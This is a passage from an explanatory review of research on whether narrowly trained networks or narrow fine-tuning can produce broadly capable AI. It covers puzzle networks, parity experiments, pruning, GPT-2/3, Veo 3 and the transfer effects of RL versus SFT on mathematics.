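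Developers have also used the ideas behind HRM in language models. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) adds HRM's recurrent mechanism to a small language model trained on varied text. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports competitive performance from a related design with far less computing than usual and without web-scale raw text. If that result holds up, broad competence may need less data than is now typically used. But these models reuse HRM's design rather than the skills of a trained puzzle solver, much as AlphaZero's algorithm was reused from Go to chess.

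Some of the puzzle experiments include a simple scaffold. TRM's standard procedure runs the network on 1,000 variants of the test grid, converts the answers back to the original form and takes a majority vote. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 29.25% to 40%. Giving a model more steps to revise its answer can also help. On Sudoku, the model of Glass and colleagues went from 91.2% with 16 improvement steps to 96.7% with 64. These additions make the networks better at the kinds of puzzle they trained on but don't enable them to attempt other work.

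These experiments do not connect a puzzle network to a search engine, a code interpreter or any other outside tool, so they cannot rule out that tools would broaden it. Researchers who want a broad system with tools would normally start from a language model, and may have had little reason to try anything else. It would also be difficult in practice, because a network that outputs coloured grids cannot write a search query or read the results. Someone could assign certain outputs to tool calls, but the network would still have to learn when to call a tool and how to use what it returns. If the network then became general, the new training or the tools would probably explain most of the change.

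### Narrow skills that needed broader data

Sometimes a network cannot learn even a narrow skill from narrow data. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with a version of the odd-or-even problem, the earlier example of something a network can easily represent but struggles to learn.

The input strings of zeros and ones had 64 positions for the problem and four extra positions that acted as switches. Each switch selected a simple task, working out whether four particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. Turning on all four switches selected a composite task, doing the same for all 16 positions together. The network was never told which positions mattered and saw only examples with the correct answers.

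The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the composite task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. The composite task made up only a fifth of the mix, so the second group failed despite seeing about five times as many examples of it.

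The simple tasks probably help by supplying intermediate results. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four simple tasks can calculate their answers first and then combine them, which is like solving another problem with only four inputs. A network with two hidden layers can calculate the answers in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

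This suggests that broad training can make a system better even at a single job. It also suggests that starting narrow and adding breadth later may fail, because the system may get stuck before it learns the narrow task. But the extra data covered exactly the four skills that the composite task required, so they were not broad in the way that web text is. Adding 604 unrelated tasks might not have helped at all. The experiment also mixed the simple and composite tasks from the start, so it did not test whether a network that had failed at the composite task could learn it once the simple tasks were added.

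Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a large body of text. TRM is another counterexample, since it learned difficult Sudoku from Sudoku alone. It is an open question how often real skills depend on one another as strongly as those in Michaud and colleagues' experiment.

### Extracting a narrow system from a general one

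If a narrow skill is easier to learn as part of broad training, developers could train a general model first and then derive a smaller, specialized one from it. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways to do this. Pruning removes parts of the network, such as individual neurons, and then retrains the rest on the narrow task. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the original's outputs.

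The first experiment tested pruning and distillation on handwritten digits, starting from a network that could recognise all ten. The narrow task was to recognise the even digits with at least 97% accuracy. For a given amount of data, pruning produced smaller networks than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

The second comparison used language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python files. For distillation, they trained new small networks to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning again performed much better for a given model size and amount of data, but they call this finding tentative because they did not tune every method carefully.

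Counting only the Python files in the data budget favors the pruned model, because it inherited weights from Llama's pretraining while the distilled networks started from random weights. The comparison is useful to a developer who already has a general model, but it does not show that starting from a general model takes less training overall.

After retraining, models that had lost parts at random performed about as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. The knowledge that Python requires is evidently not confined to one set of neurons that developers could keep while discarding the rest. In the networks trained on odd-or-even problems, cutting away as much as possible while keeping one composite skill often left part of an unrelated skill. An extra round of training that penalised unnecessary connections removed it.

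These remnants matter when testing whether fine-tuning can make a narrow system general. A language model pruned to write Python may do one job, but it was trained on broad data. If it learned to translate French after a little fine-tuning, it might only be recovering an ability that pruning had damaged. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, so they do not know how much else survived.

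They also suggest that the prospects for strong narrow systems depend on what a model's intelligence consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer only the ones they need. If it is closer to a single general algorithm, they may struggle to build a narrow system that matches a general one.

### Training on procedural data first

The best evidence that narrow training can be useful far outside its own domain comes from language models trained first on procedural data, meaning sequences generated by simple rules. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (*Learning Music Helps You Read*, 2020) trained networks on sequences such as music, computer code or matching brackets. They then froze everything except the word embeddings, which they trained on Spanish text. Networks that started with structured sequences predicted Spanish better than those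 that started with random ones. Since most of each network stayed fixed, the improvement must have come from something the networks learned from the structured sequences.

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang, Patel and colleagues trained models on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some rules soon produce a uniform row or a repeating pattern, while others produce complex behaviour. The researchers trained a separate model on each rule, then adapted the models to reasoning problems and to predicting chess moves. Models trained on more complex rules generally did better, though very chaotic rules often gave worse results.

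These findings are evidence that a narrowly trained network can learn something useful for other tasks. Predicting an automaton may teach a network to keep track of earlier symbols and apply a rule to them consistently, which also helps in chess. But the tests covered only a few tasks, and each model needed further training for the new task. The earlier training therefore helped with learning chess faster, which doesn't show that a model could play it without preparation.

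*Between Circuits and Chomsky*, a 2025 paper by Hu, Petty and colleagues, measured how much broad training a model can skip if it first trains on a formal language (a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets). A model with a billion parameters trained this way predicted ordinary text as accurately as one trained only on text. It used a third fewer training tokens in total, but still needed more than a billion tokens of text. Some of the attention mechanisms it had developed on the formal language remained important for handling grammar.

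## Tests of models trained with one simple objective on broad data

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the simple objective of predicting the next piece of text, using about 8 million web pages on many subjects. The model could translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks.

### How prediction rewards other skills

Pretraining raises the probability that a model gives to each passage x in its data, which is the product of its probabilities for the pieces s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, each given all the earlier ones:

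$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

Training can favour learning translation or arithmetic even though the formula has no term for either. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The French word for cheese is fromage". A model that has learned some French will give "fromage" a higher probability than one that hasn't, so training favours learning some French. In the same way, training on a page with a worked sum favours learning arithmetic, and training on a long recipe favours learning to keep track of the ingredients.

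Radford, Wu and colleagues made this argument more formally in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. A translation exercise can be written as a single text containing an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training scores only the model's predictions of the French sentence, while language modelling scores its predictions of the whole text. A model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would therefore also predict the French sentence as well as possible.

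No real model predicts that well, so the argument doesn't establish which skills a model will learn or how good it will be at them. In a preliminary experiment with artificial data, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with supervised training. A model of limited size would probably learn the skills that improve many predictions first, and those that matter on only a few pages late or never.

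### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 learned to translate some French even though OpenAI had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training data. Radford and colleagues found about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. They showed GPT-2 some sentences paired with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. It scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. That beat several earlier systems that had learned to translate without paired texts, though the best such system scored 33.5. GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list.

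In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. They put examples of a task in the prompt, without further training. After seeing examples of three-digit addition, GPT-3 answered 80.2% of new problems correctly. A version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% right, so broad data were not enough for this skill without a large model.

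Memorisation could explain very little of this result. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 addition problems and found only 17 of them. GPT-3 also often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

### Visual tasks posed to Veo 3

Video generators provide a similar test outside language. Google's Veo 3 produces short videos from written descriptions. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether Veo 3 could also do other visual tasks "zero-shot", meaning from an instruction alone, with no training for the task.

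For each task, the researchers gave Veo 3 an image to use as the first frame of a video and a written prompt describing how the scene should change. For mazes, the image showed white paths between black walls, and the prompt described a red circle sliding along the paths to a green one. Veo 3 generated eight seconds of video, and a program checked the frames for illegal moves. For edge detection, the prompt described every edge in a photograph turning into a black outline while the objects faded away.

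The study tested 62 tasks informally, with 12 videos each, and seven more systematically. It used 18,384 videos, including those from the older Veo 2. In the informal tests, Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 attempts but popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. When asked to show two ropes being tied together, it produced ropes that moved in impossible ways.

The table gives results from five of the systematic tests. Segmentation means colouring in each object in a photograph separately. The score is the area where the model's shape and the correct shape overlap, divided by the total area the two shapes cover. Nano Banana is Google's image editor.

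| Task | Veo 3's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection (0 to 1, best of 10 videos) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised model |
| Segmentation (0 to 1, best of 10 videos) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana |
| 5×5 mazes (solved at least once in 10 videos) | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Lining up animals (right number at least once in 10 videos) | up to 93% | about 69% for random guessing |
| Completing a symmetrical shape (one video) | 48% with the best prompt | 8% with the worst prompt |

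Most of these scores count the best of ten videos, so they describe what Veo 3 can do rather than what it usually does. A model with a 14% chance of solving any given maze on each attempt would solve 78% of mazes within ten attempts. Retrying is practical for mazes because a program can recognise a correct route, but picking out the best segmentation requires already knowing the answer. The animal test is also fairly easy to pass by chance, because there were between one and nine animals and random guesses would be right at least once in ten tries about 69% of the time.

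The symmetry results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Veo 3 had to mirror the left half of a coloured grid onto the right. On random patterns, its score ranged from 4% to 68% across ten prompts describing the same task. If only the worst prompt were tried before fine-tuning, the model could therefore seem to have gained a new ability, the same false impression that the chat formatting gave with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

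Some failures were systematic. In a test of visual analogies, Veo 3 had to change one object in the same way that another had changed. It often managed changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing. It tended to turn or flip the object along the wrong axis, and taking a majority vote over several videos made the results worse.

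### The role of the prompt rewriter

Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo 3 through a service in which a language model rewrites prompts before the video model receives them, so some of the reasoning could have come from the language model. They think this likely explains Veo 3's success at a simple Sudoku, and they treat the rewriter and the video generator as one system.

As a check, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, images of some of the key tasks. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone. It did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it was given them as text characters, so at least part of its difficulty was in reading the images.

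The check makes it unlikely that the rewriter supplied the maze routes, but running Veo 3 without the rewriter would test this more directly. The rewriter is less of a concern for edge detection and segmentation, because a rewritten prompt could hardly specify the exact outline of everything in a photograph.

### How reliably video models reason

Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that video models are on their way to becoming general-purpose models for vision, much as language models have become for text. They acknowledge that specialised models are still better at many of the tasks, but point out that specialised models also outperformed GPT-3 on many tasks. They also rely on the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3, which Google announced about five months apart. That improvement was large, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of data, size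 and training method.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including following paths, rotating objects, reading charts and examining medical images. "CoF" stands for chain of frames, the idea that a video model could work through a problem frame by frame, as a language model does step by step in a chain of thought. Each model made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria.

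OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average score, 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45. Both did much better on visual stability (2.32 and 1.89) than on following the instructions (0.59 and 0.54). Guo and colleagues conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. They think the models mostly reproduce familiar visual patterns, which works for short, simple movements but fails over many steps or under strict geometric rules.

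The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues count any success as a sign that the model has the ability, while Guo and colleagues average over all six videos. A model that solves a maze once in seven attempts would have the ability by the first standard but be unreliable by the second. MME-CoF is small, with about five prompts per category, and some prompts require specialist knowledge. Veo 3 scored lowest, 0.30, on medical images, where it often did not recognise the terms in the prompt.

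Scoring only the end of a video can also make a model look better than it is. In *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), the final frame was correct in 66% of cases for Veo 3.1 and 70% for Sora 2, but both scored below 30% when the whole video had to be valid. This doesn't undermine Veo 3's maze results, because that test checked the route for illegal moves.

Newer video models do better but are still unreliable. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on 27 tasks, such as untying a knot, using realistic images. The score multiplies progress towards the goal by how well the video keeps to the rules, so a video that does nothing scores badly even though it breaks no rules. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, ahead of Sora 2 at 36.7 and Veo 3.1 at 32.0. The researchers chose tasks on which at least one model had succeeded and at least one had failed in an early trial.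 The absolute scores partly reflect that choice, so the comparison between models is more informative.

### Narrow objectives and narrow data

A system trained with a simple objective is not necessarily narrow, because what it learns also depends on its data. A network trained to predict the next move in Go records would learn about Go, whereas the same kind of objective applied to web text produced GPT-3. Veo 3 is specialised, since Google built it to make videos, but its abilities suggest that its training videos covered a great deal of the visual world. When it solved mazes and detected edges, prompts brought out abilities it had acquired in its original training, so these results don't show a narrow system becoming general.

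A model's training data may also include examples of a task that nobody explicitly trained it to do. Radford and colleagues found translations in GPT-2's English training pages, including a remark that the word "perfume" sounds better in French, as "parfum". Video training data could similarly include people solving mazes or restoring old photographs. Veo 3 segmented objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 against 0.66), and Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this may be because green screens are so common in video. A study by He and colleagues found that video models failed more often on line drawings and other abstract images than on realistic ones, which also suggests that the models depend on resemblance to their training data.

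A task can be more or less new to a model. Most of the addition problems in GPT-3's test were almost certainly not in its training data, but other addition problems surely were. Brown and colleagues invented a task that was more likely to be new. They inserted a random space or punctuation mark between each pair of letters in a word, and GPT-3 had to recover the word. It succeeded about 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100 examples.

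Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt, though they could not rule out that the training data contained something similar. The examples may also have helped simply by clarifying the instruction. Even with 100 examples, GPT-3 scored below 1% on another of their invented tasks, which was to spell reversed words the right way round.

A cleaner test would remove every example of a task from a broad dataset, train a new model on the rest and check whether it can still do the task. Dalla Riva's bracket experiment did this on a small scale, and the new model could not. OpenAI unintentionally ran an incomplete version of this test when it removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training data, and GPT-2 could still translate from French, though badly.

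## Experiments that fine-tune a general model on one subject

Developers often specialise a language model by fine-tuning it on one subject. Researchers who study how this affects the model's other abilities usually choose mathematics, because a program can check the answers. If a model fine-tuned only on mathematics also gets better at writing code or answering medical questions, the fine-tuning has passed the transfer test. Studies disagree about how often that happens. All the models studied began with broad pretraining, so the experiments test whether narrow fine-tuning can broaden a general system, which is presumably easier than broadening a narrow one.

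### Learning mathematics by imitation and by reward

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two versions were trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct worked answers written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One used answers in which the larger model wrote out long reasoning first, and the other used answers it gave directly. The third version was trained by reinforcement learning (RL), making 16 attempts at each problem and receiving a reward for each correct final answer.

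The researchers tested all the versions on four mathematics benchmarks and eight others. The "other reasoning" group covers graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and exams for healthcare specialists (HeadQA). The "non-reasoning" group covers conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following precise instructions (IFEval) and spotting made-up claims (HaluEval). The table gives each group's mean score in per cent.

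| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT on thinking traces | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT on direct answers | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Two of the "other reasoning" means differ from those Huan and colleagues print. They give 60.0 for the RL version and 45.2 for the version trained by SFT on direct answers, but the four scores they list for each version average 51.0 and 44.1.

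All three versions improved at mathematics and other reasoning. On the non-reasoning tasks, the RL version gained about 7.5 points, while the two SFT versions lost about 17 and 25. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL on mathematics generalises well and that SFT often makes a model forget general abilities.

The two methods differed in more than imitation and reward. Both trained on the problems about one and a half times, but the RL version also made more than a million attempts of its own. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for SFT. Huan and colleagues found that SFT moved the model's predictions much further from the base model's than RL did, even on prompts unrelated to mathematics. Larger updates could account for some of that difference.

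In a wider comparison, all nine SFT models scored lower on average at non-reasoning tasks than the models they started from, while five of six RL models scored higher. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruct models, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and every RL model started from a base model. Instruct models can start with higher scores, which leaves more room for a drop. On HaluEval, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.6 in its instruct version and 17.2 in its base version.

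### The Transferability Index

To compare models that improved at mathematics by different amounts, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark they calculate the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the base model's score. They average these gains within a group, then divide by the average gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{group}} = \frac{\text{mean relative gain in the group}}{\text{mean relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100.$$

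An index of 100 means the other tasks improved as much as mathematics did, in relative terms, and a negative index means they got worse.

The RL version's relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 3.285, 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211, an average of 1.759. Its relative gains on the non-reasoning tasks were 1.820 on CoQA, 0.093 on MC-TACO, 0.012 on IFEval and 0.140 on HaluEval, an average of 0.516. Dividing 0.516 by 1.759 gives an index of 29.3%.

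Most of that comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a large relative gain because the starting score was so low. Without CoQA, the average relative gain on the other three tasks is 0.082 and the index is about 5%. The index for other reasoning depends just as heavily on ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The formula gives about 84% with ACPBench (Huan and colleagues report 79.6%) and about 15% without it.

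The index can also be misleading when a model has learned little mathematics, because the divisor is then small. On non-reasoning tasks, the model trained with SFT on direct answers has an index of −250% and the one trained with SFT on thinking traces has −41%, although the model trained on thinking traces lost more points.

### Abilities and answer formats

It would be surprising if a 14-billion-parameter language model could answer only a tenth of simple questions about a given passage. The base model's score of 10.7% on ACPBench is even more surprising, because the test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model probably often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program accepted.

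A partial replication supports this. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, started from the same base model as Huan and colleagues and used essentially the same mathematics problems. The model scored 54.3 on ACPBench before RL and 66.1 after. The final score is almost the same as Huan and colleagues', but the gain is 12 points instead of 55. The larger gain therefore seems to come mainly from how each group tested the base model, much as the chat formatting exaggerated the effect of RL in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

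Format may explain some of the losses too. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. It averaged 70.1 on the four non-reasoning tasks with reasoning turned off and 29.3 with it turned on. The weights were the same in both modes, so forgetting can't explain this gap.

Thinking aloud can spoil an answer. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The RL version did so. An SFT version began with "Okay, so I need to write an email", which broke the rule, and then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens. This seems to be a bad habit rather than a loss of the ability to write emails. Thinking aloud cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the version that imitated direct answers also fell to 29.0.

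### Studies that found weaker transfer

Other experiments with RL have found less transfer than Huan and colleagues did. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available RL models with the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, the RL models gained 2.87 percentage points on the subjects their RL had covered and lost 3.19 points on all others. The most extreme case was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that gained 30 points at coding and lost 23 elsewhere.

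The disagreement with Huan and colleagues probably comes partly from the models used as starting points. Most of those in Hu and colleagues' study could already follow instructions and answer coherently before RL. Seven of the 18 had also learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model. RL could not improve these models much by teaching them to give readable answers, because they already did.

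Hu and colleagues also ran their own training experiment, because most of the existing models differed in both training data and methods. They used RL to train three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. They report that training on mathematics and programming helped with each other but not with law, finance or medicine. They attribute this to RL transferring between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. However, they also found that training on the knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and programming. If similarity were all that mattered, transfer should work in both directions.

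Increasing model size did not turn mathematical training into general improvement in experiments by Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025). In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, they used RL to train Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models kept improving on new mathematics tests, from school to competition problems, but their gains in programming and science were marginal, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

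Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, got almost the opposite result for puzzles. They trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, or on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. HumanEval and MBPP test how well a model writes short programs. The solver works out who is lying in Knights and Knaves, and which person has which house, pet and so on in Zebra puzzles.

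| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, trained on DeepScaleR | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, trained on CountDown | 23.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruct | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruct, trained on DeepScaleR | 78.1 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics improves a model's puzzle-solving but harms its programming. Training on DeepScaleR raised the base model's average puzzle score from 9.1 to 24.1 and lowered its average programming score from 67.5 to 60.6. Training on CountDown lowered the average programming score to 29.6.

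DeepScaleR raised the base model's score on one of the two programming tests by 12 points and lowered it on the other by 26. A general loss of programming ability is unlikely to explain both changes. The prompts may have contributed, since Li and colleagues included three worked examples for MBPP and none for HumanEval.

The Zebra scores suggest that the base model had a problem with the format. Its score rose from near zero to about 21 after training on either kind of mathematics, and to 31 after training on programming instead. The instruct model scored 31.5 before any of this training, and training on mathematics slightly lowered its score. The Knights and Knaves scores are better evidence of real transfer, because training on mathematics improved both models, the instruct model by 15 points. Li and colleagues also found transfer in the other direction, since training the base model on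 Knights and Knaves alone raised its MATH-500 score from 56.4 to 68.4.

### Learning to use a code interpreter

Training on mathematics might also give a model a technique that it can use in other subjects. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The model could write and run a short program, read the result and continue, up to 10 times per problem. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for calling the interpreter in the right format.

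The researchers then tested the models with the same tool on three broader sets of questions, covering subjects such as physics, biology and business.

| Model | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, no added training | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| Tool, no added training | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Tool, RL on mathematics | 53.2 | 62.0 |

The models did worse when given the tool without training, so they had to learn how to use it. Training on mathematics also helped them in other quantitative subjects, which makes sense because a program that solves an equation works equally well for a problem in chemistry. The improvement was smaller on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, than on the other two test sets, at least one of which also contains mathematics questions. The smaller model's GPQA score rose from 32.4 to 35.6.

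There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. The main results do not include a model that learned the same mathematics by RL without the tool, so some of the improvement could have come from learning the mathematics rather than from using the tool. Chen and colleagues also describe the untrained models as instruct versions, but their 32-billion-parameter model scored 43.1 on MATH-500, close to the 42.8 that Huan and colleagues measured for the base version of that model and far below the 80.0 they measured for the instruct version. If Chen and colleagues compared against base models, or tested instruct models in a way that lowered their scores, the gains would again include learning to answer in the right form.

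### Opposite results from the same problems

Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that transfer depends on the starting model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruct model from Google, by RL on the same mathematics problems. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The table shows some of them.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
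|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Gemma had already been through instruction training and Qwen had not, so the two models differ in more than family. On six of the eight benchmarks, Qwen improved and Gemma got worse, as one would expect if RL gave Qwen some of the question-answering skill that Gemma already had. The pattern reverses on ToolUse, so this cannot explain every result. Gemma also learned little mathematics, rising only from 80.9 to 82.9 on MATH-500, so it had less to transfer. In a few cases where the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, such as HeadQA, the changes are under one point and may be noise.

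Results varied even between studies that used the same base model. Huan and colleagues' RL version of Qwen improved slightly on IFEval and by five points on HaluEval, while Cheng and colleagues' version lost nearly seven points on each. Cheng and colleagues' version also scored only 33.1 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, compared with 55.7 for Huan and colleagues' version. Cheng and colleagues' SFT version scored 63.0, so RL no longer had an advantage at mathematics. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps instead of 140 and tested differently, but neither difference obviously explains such large gaps.

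SFT again hurt performance outside mathematics more than RL did. Qwen got worse on 10 of the 14 benchmarks and Gemma on all 14. Both fell to 0.0 on HaluEval, a yes-or-no benchmark. A model that always answered "yes" would score higher, so these models must have stopped giving usable answers.

Some losses under RL were also due to format. When prompted in ToolUse for five facts about axolotls, Qwen's base version made a single correct tool call. The RL version made the same call but then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, so its answer was wrong. Another error, on HaluEval, was factual. The base version rejected the claim that the modern magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, which the background text dated to the 1840s, but the RL version accepted it.

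### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by separating two parts of solving a problem. The model first chooses a strategy, such as working through an equation or trying every case, and then carries it out. If M is the set of strategies that can solve the problem, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{z \in M} P(z)\, P(\text{correct} \mid z),$$

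where P(z) is the probability of choosing strategy z. A model can therefore improve without getting better at any strategy, if it chooses good ones more often.

RL on mathematics strengthens the strategies that earn rewards on mathematics problems. In the theory, these preferences carry over to a new task to the extent that the model represents the task in a similar way to the training problems. Call the strategies that training favours most strongly for the new task S. If training continues to its limit, the model chooses only from S, in the same proportions as the base model did. The probability of choosing a strategy that works becomes

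$$P_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{P_0(S \cap M)}{P_0(S)},$$

where P<sub>0</sub> is the base model's probability. If S and M have no strategy in common, this is zero, and RL has suppressed every strategy that works.

For example, suppose a base model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that training on mathematics eliminates C while keeping A and B in the same proportion. If only B works on a new task, the chance of using it rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8). If only C works, the chance of using it falls from 20% to zero. The same training therefore helps on one task and causes failure on another, and the results would differ for a model with different initial probabilities.

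On this account, SFT is riskier than RL because it strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, whereas RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems. The choice of teacher also matters. Qwen3-32B wrote the worked answers, and its strategies may have been closer to the smaller Qwen model's than to Gemma's, which would fit Gemma's heavier losses.

To see whether real models behave this way, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after RL. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the strategy in each answer and grouped the answers that used the same one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a certain distance apart in a list. The base model used three strategies across its 16 answers. After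 RL, all 16 used the fastest of them, a binary search through a sorted list.

The fall in the number of strategies supports the idea that RL concentrates a model's choices. The rest of the theory is harder to test. Cheng and colleagues did not measure which strategies training should favour on each benchmark, so the theory can be made to fit almost any pattern of gains and losses afterwards. It also assumes that training does not change how the model represents problems. A theory without this assumption might allow for more kinds of transfer.

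### Whether RL adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more likely to use those it has. One way to investigate is to let the base model try many times. If it eventually solves the same problems, RL may only have made success more frequent. The usual measure is Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

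$$\text{Pass@}N = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - (1-p)^N\right].$$

Pass@1 and Pass@N can rank two models differently. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt has a Pass@1 of 2% but a Pass@1024 of practically 100%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

Cheng and colleagues describe conflicting earlier results. Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) found that RL models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but base models solved more problems when given many. Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer RL training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in Qwen after RL on mathematics, as the table shows. The base model rarely succeeds on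 BoxNet, a task from a collection called Reasoning Gym.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The AIME results are weak evidence about Pass@1024, because each year's test has only 30 problems. Pass@1024 fell by two problems on the 2024 test and rose by two on the 2025 test, and most of these changes depend on one to three correct answers out of 1,024. The BoxNet result is more persuasive, with Gemma's Pass@1024 also rising, from 16% to 30%, even though its Pass@1 fell.

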